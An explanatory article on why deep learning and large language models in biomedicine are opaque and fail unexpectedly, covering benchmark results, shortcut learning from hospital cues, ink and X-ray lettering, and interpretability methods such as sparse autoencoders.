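# Opacity and unexpected errors of deep learning and large language models in biomedicine

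## Deep learning in biomedicine and what expert-level performance means

Deep learning is a family of methods in which a computer program learns a task from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. In biomedicine, researchers and companies apply it to photographs of retinas and skin lesions, X-rays and hospital records. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have extended it to text-based tasks such as answering medical examination questions, proposing diagnoses and interviewing patients.

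On several of these tasks, the systems score as well as specialists or better. Yet their developers usually cannot explain why a system gave a particular answer or predict which patient it will get wrong next. Opacity usually means the difficulty of finding out, from a model's internal numbers or its outputs, what led it to a given answer. This difficulty makes errors harder to anticipate. A doctor who knew the rule a program uses to read scans could work out where the rule fails, but without it, people discover the mistakes one at a time, sometimes in patients.

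### How the models acquire their skill

A deep neural network is a large mathematical function. It passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic, and the result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) trained such a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. They used 128,175 photographs, each graded three to seven times by members of a panel of 54 US ophthalmologists and senior trainees.

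Training is a loop. The network takes in the pixels of one photograph and computes a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability of disease. A formula called the loss then turns the gap between that estimate and the doctors' grade into a penalty. One common choice is

$$L = -\log p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct grade. A network that gave the correct grade 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.1; one that gave it 0.1 incurs a loss of 2.3. An algorithm called backpropagation works out, for every parameter $\theta$, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and the parameter moves a small step $\eta$ in the direction that lowers it:

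$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

Training runs through the whole collection many times. The retinal network had 22 million parameters, enough that it could keep fitting the training photographs more closely after it had stopped improving on new ones. The team therefore held back a fifth of the images and stopped training when performance on those peaked. For the final output, they averaged the outputs of ten networks.

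The network received only pictures and grades, and nobody marked the haemorrhages for it. It uses the features it does because they lowered the loss during training, and a feature with no medical meaning lowers the loss just as well if it happens to accompany the disease in the training pictures.

A large language model is also a deep neural network, but its input is text instead of pixels. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. During the first and longest phase of training, the correct answer is the token that came next in a real document, so no doctor has to grade anything and developers can use a large part of the text on the internet. The penalty is again the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token.

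To produce an answer, the program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. After "cough, fever and a new infiltrate on the chest X-ray suggest", a well-trained model gives "pneumonia" a high probability. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* (2026), a primer for clinicians in the *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine*, explains attention, the component that makes this work over long passages. Attention computes how much each part of the text matters to each other part, so a finding early in a case history can affect a word much later. Developers then tune the model on narrower material, such as good answers to requests. This changes which continuations are probable, but not the token-by-token procedure. AHRQ, the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, points out that developers optimise these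 models to predict a likely next word, not to verify facts.

### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Claims of expert-level performance on images rest on counts of right and wrong answers. Two ratios matter:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{diseased cases flagged}}{\text{all diseased cases}} \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{\text{healthy cases cleared}}{\text{all healthy cases}}$$

One of the two test sets that Gulshan and colleagues used contained 8,788 usable photographs, and 683 of them showed retinopathy or swelling serious enough for a referral. The algorithm flagged 617 of the 683 and missed 66, a sensitivity of 90.3%. The other 8,105 counted as "healthy", meaning free of the condition the test looks for. The algorithm cleared 7,955 of these and wrongly flagged 150, a specificity of 98.1%.

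Those figures depend on a threshold, because the network outputs a probability and someone has to decide how high it must be before the patient is referred to a specialist. At a lower threshold, which the team chose for screening, sensitivity rose to 97.5% and specificity fell to 93.4%, which meant about 17 missed images and 535 false alarms.

Varying the threshold from 0 to 1 traces a curve of the available trade-offs between sensitivity and specificity. The area under this curve, the AUC, is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The retinal algorithm reached 0.991 on this test set and 0.990 on the other, which came from three French hospitals.

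These measures are all averages over a collection of cases. A clinic that knows an algorithm's sensitivity precisely can estimate how many patients it will miss, but cannot tell which ones.

### The specialists in the early comparisons

An AUC of 0.99 also depends on how the correct answers were set. In the retinal study, Gulshan and colleagues chose eight board-certified ophthalmologists to grade one test set and seven to grade the other, based on the consistency of their earlier grading. The majority vote of these doctors counted as the correct answer, and the algorithm's performance was compared with that of the same doctors. The doctors often disagreed. On images that the majority judged to need a referral, average agreement in the larger set was 77.7%, and all eight agreed on only 19.6%. If most of the panel missed a subtle sign, an algorithm that caught it would be scored as wrong.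 "Expert-level" in this study therefore means close agreement with a panel's majority about one disease in one photograph. Gulshan and colleagues said that the algorithm could not replace a full eye examination.

Later work partly addressed this weakness. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, published in 2019, tested an algorithm on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, using diagnoses from an international panel of retinal specialists as the reference standard. The algorithm's sensitivity for disease needing referral was 0.97, against 0.74 for the human graders, and its specificity was 0.96, against 0.98. It therefore detected much more disease with slightly more false alarms, in a population much closer to the one a screening service would see.

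Skin cancer offers an even more reliable reference standard, since a biopsy settles whether a lesion was malignant. Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, trained a network on about 129,000 images covering 2,032 diseases, then compared it with at least 21 board-certified dermatologists on lesions with biopsy results. From each image, the dermatologists chose whether to biopsy or treat the lesion, or to reassure the patient. The network's AUC exceeded 0.91 on all three tests (common skin cancers, melanomas, and melanomas seen through a magnifying instrument), and most of the dermatologists' results fell below its curve.

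These tests were small, with between 111 and just over 130 images each, and the dermatologists could not see the patient's history or examine the skin. Both the network and the dermatologists did less well on a broader task. When Esteva and colleagues asked for one of nine disease categories, the network was right 55.4% of the time and two dermatologists were right 53.3% and 55.0% of the time. Dermatologists supplied the labels for this task, often without a biopsy to confirm them.

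The comparison extended to language models in December 2022, when Singhal, Azizi and colleagues published *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022). They tested Flan-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on the MedQA benchmark, a fixed set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions with agreed answers, written in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Flan-PaLM scored 67.6%, more than 17 percentage points above the previous best. The pass mark is roughly 60%.

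Flan-PaLM did much worse when it had to write long answers to questions from the public. A panel of clinicians judged that only 61.9% of these answers agreed with scientific consensus. After the team tuned the model on a few example answers to create Med-PaLM, the share rose to 92.6%, compared with 92.9% for clinicians' answers to similar questions. Singhal and colleagues still described Med-PaLM as "inferior to clinicians" overall. The 67.6% score on the licensing examination belongs to Flan-PaLM, although Med-PaLM is often remembered as the model that passed.

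### Examinations and clinics in 2026

Licensing examination questions are no longer difficult for the best models. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, ran fourteen models on the same MedQA questions in September 2026. The best two, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, scored 94.7%, and the strongest models exceeded the human-expert baseline. The weakest scored 67.5%, almost the same as Flan-PaLM, the best model in the world four years earlier. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when scores are so close to the top that it no longer distinguishes between good models. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) compared 61 models in *Medmarks* and judged most of the question sets from the Med-PaLM study to be saturated. They found much more room for improvement on MedXpertQA, a set of specialist-level questions, where the average score was about 24%, though that average includes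 many small models and developers have since replaced the strongest ones. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the models had to supply the answer themselves instead of choosing from a list.

Researchers have therefore turned to conversations with patients, in which the system must choose what to ask. In *SymptomAI*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) randomised 13,917 Fitbit app users among five AI agents that interviewed them about their symptoms. The agents' lists of possible diagnoses were more accurate than those of independent clinicians, with 2.56 times the odds of being correct. However, the clinicians worked from the agents' dialogues and could not ask their own questions, and the study judged accuracy against the diagnoses users later reported. Video consultations are harder for AI systems. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears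 and a Voice*, Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026) staged 120 simulated consultations with ten hospital residents playing the patients. Their system matched primary care physicians on triage (judging how urgently a patient needs care), but the physicians did better overall.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to ordinary practice. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a Boston primary care clinic had a text conversation with AMIE, a system built on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, before their visit. AMIE took a history and offered possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. A physician watched every conversation live and never had to stop one, but once corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as a future one. The clinic excluded emergencies, pregnancies and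 mental health complaints.

Eight weeks later, three internists read the records of the 98 patients who had completed both steps and settled on a final diagnosis for each. The final diagnosis was among the first seven entries in AMIE's list for 90% of patients, in the top three for 75%, and in first place for 56%. Evaluators also compared AMIE with the clinic's attending physicians, residents and nurse practitioners, without knowing which source they were rating. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the treatment plans, but rated the staff's plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

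This is good evidence that such a system can work in a real clinic under supervision, but weaker evidence that it performs as well as clinicians. Ninety-eight patients are too few to rule out a modest difference, and the staff's diagnoses were not independent of AMIE's, because the clinic sent them AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses before the visit. For 52 of the patients, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, which often rested on the judgement of a clinician who may have read AMIE's suggestions. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for these patients.

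In the clinic, Brodeur and colleagues also tracked how the probabilities that AMIE assigned to its candidate diagnoses changed with each turn of the conversation. AMIE's uncertainty shrank by a similar amount whether its final list was right or wrong, so a physician watching those probabilities would have had little warning that the list was wrong.

### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine thinks*, on systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm reaches its results. These reasons also apply in medicine and require different remedies.

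Secrecy is the simplest kind of opacity. A company may withhold its model's design, size or training data. The developers of the two top-scoring models on MedQA in 2026 have not disclosed how many parameters the models have. Without the training data, Nananukul and Kejriwal could not directly measure whether a model had memorised the examination questions. Disclosure or an outside audit would solve this problem.

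Another obstacle is doctors' lack of training. Most have never studied the mathematics of neural networks and would understand little of a model's code if a company shared it. Teaching helps, and the Cleveland Clinic primer is an attempt to teach them.

The remaining source of opacity is the scale and character of the computation itself. It matters most for what follows because neither disclosure nor teaching removes it. Anyone can download GPT-OSS 120B, one of the models in the 2026 comparison, and inspect all of its 117 billion parameters, but reading them at one per second would take about 3,700 years, and no single parameter stands for pneumonia. AHRQ describes predictions as coming from patterns spread over many layers of numerical weights, with no logical structure that a person could follow.

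In the retinal study, for example, Gulshan and colleagues had built the network, had access to all its parameters and knew as much about the method as anyone, but they still wrote that "the exact features being used are still unknown". They had gathered photographs from hundreds of clinics and many kinds of camera to lower the risk that the network was responding to quirks in how the pictures were taken, but they could not inspect the network to check whether this had worked.

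## How image and record models learn misleading cues

Gulshan and colleagues had reason to worry about their cameras, because deep networks often learn shortcuts, cues that predict the right answer in the training or test data but have no medical connection to it. A model that relies on a shortcut can score well while new patients resemble the earlier ones. It becomes unreliable under distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on. A new scanner, a different mix of patients or another hospital's practices can cause this shift.

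### Why training accepts any predictive cue

Training lowers the average loss over the training examples, which statisticians call the empirical risk:

$$\hat R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is one X-ray film, $y_i$ is its label, and $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the probability of disease that a network with parameters $\theta$ computes from the film. The formula has no term for anatomy, so two networks that output the same probabilities have the same risk, even if one responds to cloudy lung tissue and the other to lettering in the corner of the film.

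Suppose that hospital A supplies 1,000 chest films, 40% of them with pneumonia, and hospital B supplies 1,000, 2% of them with pneumonia. A model that predicts the overall rate of 21% for every film has an average loss of 0.51. A second model identifies only the hospital, and predicts 40% for every film from A and 2% for every film from B. Training favours the second model because its average loss is lower, at 0.39, even though it uses no information about the lungs.

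This model also gets a respectable AUC of about 0.79. The collection has 420 films with pneumonia and 1,580 without, giving 663,600 possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. In 392,000 pairs, the sick patient comes from hospital A and the healthy one from hospital B, and the model ranks them correctly. In 259,600 pairs, both come from the same hospital, so their scores tie, and a tie counts as half. The model ranks the other 12,000 pairs incorrectly.

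$$\text{AUC} = \frac{392{,}000 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 259{,}600}{663{,}600} \approx 0.79$$

Within each hospital, every film gets the same score, so the AUC is 0.5. A held-out test set would not expose the problem, because its films come from the same two hospitals, with the same pneumonia rates as the training films.

### Recognising the hospital instead of the pneumonia

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films, 1.2% of the NIH films and 1.0% of the Indiana films. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH films reached an AUC of 0.931 on new films pooled from those two sources. Its AUC was 0.805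 on the Mount Sinai films alone, 0.733 on the NIH films alone and 0.815 on the Indiana films. Ranking the pooled films by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

The team trained a second network to identify the hospital each film came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai films. One strong cue was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Covering the tokens would not have hidden the source. When the team divided NIH films into 49 regions, the network could identify the source with at least 95% probability from any one of about 36 regions, on average.

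Zech and colleagues then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new films from these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
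| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the link between hospital and pneumonia in the training data grew stronger, the network scored better on films from the same hospitals and worse on films from Indiana. The improvement is well supported, but the decline is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana films showed pneumonia and the margins of error overlap.

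Pooling the full data does not appear to have made the network worse. The pooled network scored 0.815 in Indiana, which was, if anything, higher than the results of networks trained on NIH films alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai films alone (0.756). But the estimate of 0.931 overstated how well the pooled network would perform in Indiana, and a hospital that bought the system because of that figure would have been disappointed.

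A model built for a single hospital can still learn misleading cues. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 films. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

Data can also shift over time. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on two image collections from one institution. The model's AUC was 0.76 on the collection that had supplied its training images, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on the other, which ran until January 2022. The effect of a shift also depends on the type of image. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) found that changing the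 scanner lowered performance in 11 of 14 settings, most for MRI and least for CT.

### Ink, lettering and invisible cues

Dermatologists often draw on the skin next to a suspicious lesion, so ink may appear more often in photographs of melanomas than of benign moles. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) measured how this ink affected a network approved in Europe as a medical device. The investigators photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, first without ink and then with violet surgical marker on the surrounding skin. The network wrongly flagged 17 of the benign moles without ink and 58 with it.

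With ink in the photographs, the network's AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922. AUC measures how well the network ranks cases, and the ranking changes little if ink raises most of the scores together. But a clinic uses a fixed threshold, and its false alarms would have more than tripled. Because both sets of photographs showed the same lesions, this is unusually direct evidence that the ink caused the errors. The network may plausibly have learned to associate ink with melanoma from inked melanomas in its training data, but the investigators did not test this.

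A more extreme version arose during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020 many research groups trained networks on COVID-19 films from one source and films of other patients from another, so any difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. A network can then "just learn to recognize datasets", as one researcher told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). That researcher worked on DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, which rebuilt such a system by combining 112,120 NIH films from before the pandemic with 408 films that others had collected from journal figures and websites.

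DeGrave and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.992 on held-back films from these sources, but only 0.76 on films from the Valencia region of Spain. They also trained on the Valencia films, expecting better results because the positive and negative films came from one region. The AUC was 0.995 on held-back Valencia films and 0.70 on the original collection. Simpler networks showed the same gap.

Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a model's output, highlighted the lettering that labels the patient's left or right side. To test this, the team swapped the lettering between a film with COVID-19 and one without. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the film without the disease rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Only four of 1,000 swaps of randomly chosen patches of the same size raised it more. The estimate for the other film stayed at about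 99% without its original lettering, so the network also used other features. Some of these may have been signs of real disease, because the team also found that cloudiness in the lungs helped to separate the two groups of films.

The way people assemble a dataset affects which misleading cues it contains. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four COVID-19 collections for two shortcuts, image sharpness and contrast. It found both in COVIDx, a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in the three collections curated by medical professionals, which could still contain other shortcuts.

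Unlike ink and lettering, some cues that networks can detect are not visible to people. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race and obtained AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays. Radiologists cannot do this, and the team could not find out how the networks did it. Differences in body mass index or disease rates explained little, and performance remained high when the team blurred or cropped the images. The result shows that information about race is available to every model trained on such X-rays, and using it will lower the loss if diagnoses or labels differ by race in the training data. It does not show that any diagnostic model uses this information.

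### When the pattern is real but the advice is dangerous

Models that learn from patient records face a different difficulty, because the records reflect what doctors did. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

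A simpler system in the same project, which produced readable rules, learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Using the rule to decide who can safely go home would be dangerous, because patients with asthma would lose the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

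The project's leaders assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, although nobody could inspect them to confirm it. They could have fixed that one error, for example by removing asthma from the inputs. But they had no way to know how many similar patterns would remain, so they chose logistic regression instead.

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each, using a model that adds up separate contributions:

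$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve for one fact, such as age, and each $f_{ij}$ covers a pair of facts. The function $g$ converts a probability into a scale on which the contributions can be added. Anyone can plot a curve, and an expert can delete or redraw it. The asthma effect appeared again. The model also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the team suspected had the same cause. The AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.843 of logistic regression, so making the model readable did not reduce accuracy here. However, the model used a few dozen named facts, whereas an X-ray consists of thousands of pixels that mean nothing individually.

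### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Even with careful data, models with the same test score can differ in important ways. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A network with millions of parameters can reach nearly the same loss with many different parameter settings, and chance factors such as the random starting values determine which one training produces.

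In the example of hospitals A and B, one network could tell the hospitals apart by the metal token and another by the contrast of the image. Both would have an AUC of 0.79 and an average loss of 0.39, and no test on films from A and B could distinguish them. At hospital C, which uses tokens like A's and a scanner like B's, one network would estimate a 40% chance of pneumonia for every patient and the other would estimate 2%.

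D'Amour and colleagues observed a milder form of this in medical models. They trained sets of networks to grade diabetic retinopathy that differed only in their random starting point. The networks performed almost identically on the usual test, but their accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera not used in training. Networks for skin conditions varied in a similar way across skin tones. An audit of one network is therefore weak evidence about another trained the same way. DeGrave's team built and audited hundreds of networks for this reason, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

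### Failures that a good average conceals

A model can also fail badly on some patients without any shift in the data. If a rare type makes up 5% of cancers and a model misses every case of it but catches all the others, its overall sensitivity is 95%, which looks excellent even if the rare type kills fastest.

Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found that chest drains can be a misleading cue for models that detect pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors treat pneumothorax by inserting a drain, a tube easily seen on an X-ray. About 80% of the pneumothorax films in the public NIH test set already showed one. A network with an overall AUC of 0.87 scored 0.94 on the cases with a drain and 0.77 on those without.

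Patients without a chest drain are the ones who need the diagnosis, because nobody has treated them yet. Zech and colleagues had warned that a model relying on drains to detect pneumothorax might clear an emergency patient because no drain was present. The NIH labels recorded pneumothorax but not drains, so this weakness was hidden until researchers labelled the drains on the X-rays.

### Do larger training sets help?

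Pathology offers the best recent evidence on scale. Developers now train foundation models, large networks that learn from millions of unlabelled pieces of tissue slides, called tiles, and convert each tile into a list of numbers. Other teams then build small diagnostic models that use those numbers as input. Foundation models can still learn misleading cues without disease labels, because their training captures whatever recurs in the images, and the effects of a laboratory's stain and scanner recur on every slide it produces.

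*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten of these models and found that all of them strongly encoded which hospital a slide came from. When a classifier built on them named the wrong cancer, the cause was often a resemblance to images of another cancer from the same hospital. Researchers now measure this with a robustness index. For each tile, they look at the tiles that the model treats as most similar and compute

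$$RI = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

where $SO$ counts neighbours with the same disease from another hospital, and $OS$ counts neighbours with another disease from the same hospital. An index of 1 means that disease decides which tiles the model groups together, and 0 means that the hospital does.

Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026), in *HERO*, compared the index for six established models and one of their own, averaged over three datasets.

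| Model | Slides used in training | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 60,000 | 0.469 |
| UNI | 100,000 | 0.598 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 0.630 |
| UNI2 | 350,000 | 0.757 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 1,000,000 | 0.814 |
| Virchow2 | 3,100,000 | 0.861 |
| HERO | 575,000 | 0.892 |

Among the six established models, those trained on more slides always had a higher index. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises an earlier comparison of 20 models, which found a correlation of 0.69 between training size and robustness, and no model that was fully robust. HERO had the highest index despite being trained on less than a fifth as many slides as Virchow2. Its developers, at the diagnostics company Caris Life Sciences, limited how often common tissue patterns appeared in training. That may explain HERO's high index, but the models also differ in design and in where their slides came from, so the comparison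 is not enough to establish the cause.

Other results suggest that the type of data and training matters at least as much as the amount. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, scored each image tile by whether it lay closer to tiles of the same disease from another hospital or to tiles of another disease from the same hospital. On a set of breast cancer slides, a general model trained on ordinary photographs had a better median score than 11 of 20 pathology models. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, found that twelve pathology models withstood image changes better than older networks did, but mid-sized models often did as well as the largest.

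A good median score can also hide failures on individual tiles. Virchow2 had one of the two best medians in the test by Grisi and colleagues, yet the hospital still outweighed the disease for 12.9% of its tiles. For the worst model, the figure was 99.3%. When the team trained simple classifiers on data in which hospital and diagnosis were increasingly correlated, models with better medians lost less accuracy.

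Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026) set a harder test in *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity*. A model is given one tile and must choose which of two others resembles it more. The correct choice shows the same tissue type from a different slide, and the wrong one shows a different tissue type from the same slide. Random guessing would score 50%. On one breast cancer dataset, five pathology models scored between 19% and 23%, so they usually matched the slide instead of the tissue. Six general-purpose language models that accept images scored higher, at 35% to 46%, but still below chance. They also had an advantage, because they were instructed to ignore differences in staining. Zhang and colleagues found that more training data did not solve the problem for the pathology models, and blamed the training method.

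Larger collections therefore seem to reduce models' reliance on the hospital as a cue without eliminating it. They help most when they add variety that breaks the link between cue and disease. Adding a million more films from hospitals A and B, at the same pneumonia rates, would only reinforce the shortcut.

### How well the remedies work

Balancing the data removes the link between hospital and diagnosis. If both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 21%, a model could no longer lower its loss by identifying the hospital. The balanced version of the Zech experiment worked as expected, with an AUC of 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. Balancing lowered the score at the training hospitals but made it a better guide to performance elsewhere. The method requires developers to know about the cue and to have a record of it for every image, and balancing by hospital does not remove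 cues from scanners or wards within a hospital.

Pathologists can extend this idea by scanning the same tissue many times. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used a public collection of 46 human tissue types, prepared with 13 staining methods and scanned on seven machines, so that the stain and scanner carried no information about the tissue. Further training made a model's numbers for the same spot more similar across conditions and its numbers for different spots less similar. The robustness index of seven foundation models rose from 0.47–0.86 to 0.84–0.91, with little change in how well they separated diseases. These scores are probably somewhat too high, because the investigators used the same index to choose which version of each model to keep, but performance also improved on several separate benchmarks. *Robustifying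 pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) made ten models less sensitive to scanners with a similar method.

External validation, which tests a model on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data, exposed the inflated scores in both the pneumonia and COVID-19 studies. It is the most useful routine check, but it misses misleading cues that also predict the diagnosis or outcome at the new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam through the body at new hospitals, with AUCs of about 0.95 or more. If either is linked to COVID-19 at both the training and new hospitals, a network that uses it will pass the test. Chest drains are a similar cue because they accompany treated pneumothorax everywhere. A model that rates asthma as protective will also look accurate in any hospital that sends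 asthmatic patients to intensive care.

Removing the cue can work very well when it lies outside the diseased area. In the skin study, cropping the inked photographs down to the lesion cut false alarms from 58 to 3, and the network still caught all 23 melanomas. The uncropped photographs without ink had produced 17 false alarms, which suggests that the surrounding skin had been misleading the network in other ways. Cues spread through the whole image are harder to remove. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, performance still dropped between hospitals after the colours of pathology slides were standardised and the models' numbers were corrected for hospital differences.

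Someone also has to notice the misleading cue. Mount Sinai stored its emergency department's films with black and white reversed, so a network could very easily recognise them. Zech and colleagues found this only afterwards, when they inspected the images by hand.

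## Why a network's computation is hard to read, and what explanation tools show

Zech and colleagues found the reversed films by looking at the pictures rather than the network's parameters. The AI company Anthropic points out in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* that each neuron in a network does only simple arithmetic. A made-up network with nine parameters can show why that arithmetic is still hard to interpret.

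### A network small enough to follow

Suppose a network estimates the probability of pneumonia from two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, $x_1$, is the cloudiness of one patch of lung. The other, $x_2$, is the brightness of the corner where technicians place their metal token. The first layer has two neurons. Each one multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and outputs zero if the total is negative:

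$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 2x_1 + 3x_2 - 1) \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + 2x_2 - 2)$$

The second layer combines the two results into a score, and a standard formula turns the score into a probability:

$$s = 2h_1 - 4h_2 - 3 \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

| Cloudy patch $x_1$ | Token $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score $s$ | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 5% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 27% |
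| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 73% |

A cloudy patch raises the probability from 5% to 27% on a film without a token, but doesn't change it on a film with one. On the film with a token, the patch adds 2 to $h_1$, which raises the score by 4, but it also switches on $h_2$, which lowers the score by 4.

The weight of −4 on $h_2$ corresponds to no medical concept and represents neither the lung nor the token, yet it determines how the patch affects the probability on a film with a token. If it were −2, the patch would raise that probability from 73% to 95%. If it were −6, the patch would lower it to 27%, so a sign of pneumonia would count as evidence against the disease. The weights on $x_1$ are 2 and 1 in all three networks, so a person who inspected only those weights could not tell the networks apart.

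Anyone can work through all the cases in a network with nine parameters, but the retinal network had 22 million. Its inputs were pixels, and most of its neurons took their inputs from other neurons, so those inputs would not have names like "patch" and "token".

### What single neurons represent

A large network would be easier to read if each neuron responded to one recognisable thing, because people could then label the neurons and follow the labels from layer to layer. For several years, most researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, believed that labelling neurons this way was hopeless. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron turned out "not to be a natural unit for human understanding". In the best-known example, a neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

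The usual explanation was superposition. A network may have to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a combination of many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. The combinations overlap, but they rarely interfere if few concepts are present at once.

If that is right, people have to separate the concepts before they can study them. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first. Its input is the list $a$ of outputs from one layer, recorded over many examples. It converts $a$ into a much longer list $f$ of "features", most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $a$ from $f$:

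$$f = \max(0,\; W_e a + b_e) \qquad \hat a = W_d f + b_d$$

Training adjusts the two matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants $b_e$ and $b_d$ to lower

$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt list, and the second penalises the use of many features at once. The researcher balances the two by choosing $\lambda$. Developers usually also fix the length of the columns of $W_d$, because otherwise the network could shrink every $f_i$ and enlarge $W_d$ to compensate. The result is a dictionary in which, ideally, each entry is active for a single concept. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) replaced the components of the small language model GPT-2 with closely related tools and found about 10 to 20 active features per token in the part that computes attention.

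That formula does not measure whether a feature has medical meaning, or any meaning, so a person or a language model has to look at the examples that activate the feature most strongly and guess what they have in common. The rebuilt list is never perfect, so the features leave out some of what the network computed. Changing $\lambda$ or using a longer list of features also changes which features are found. Autoencoders trained on networks that have random parameters and have learned nothing can still score well on some common measures of quality.

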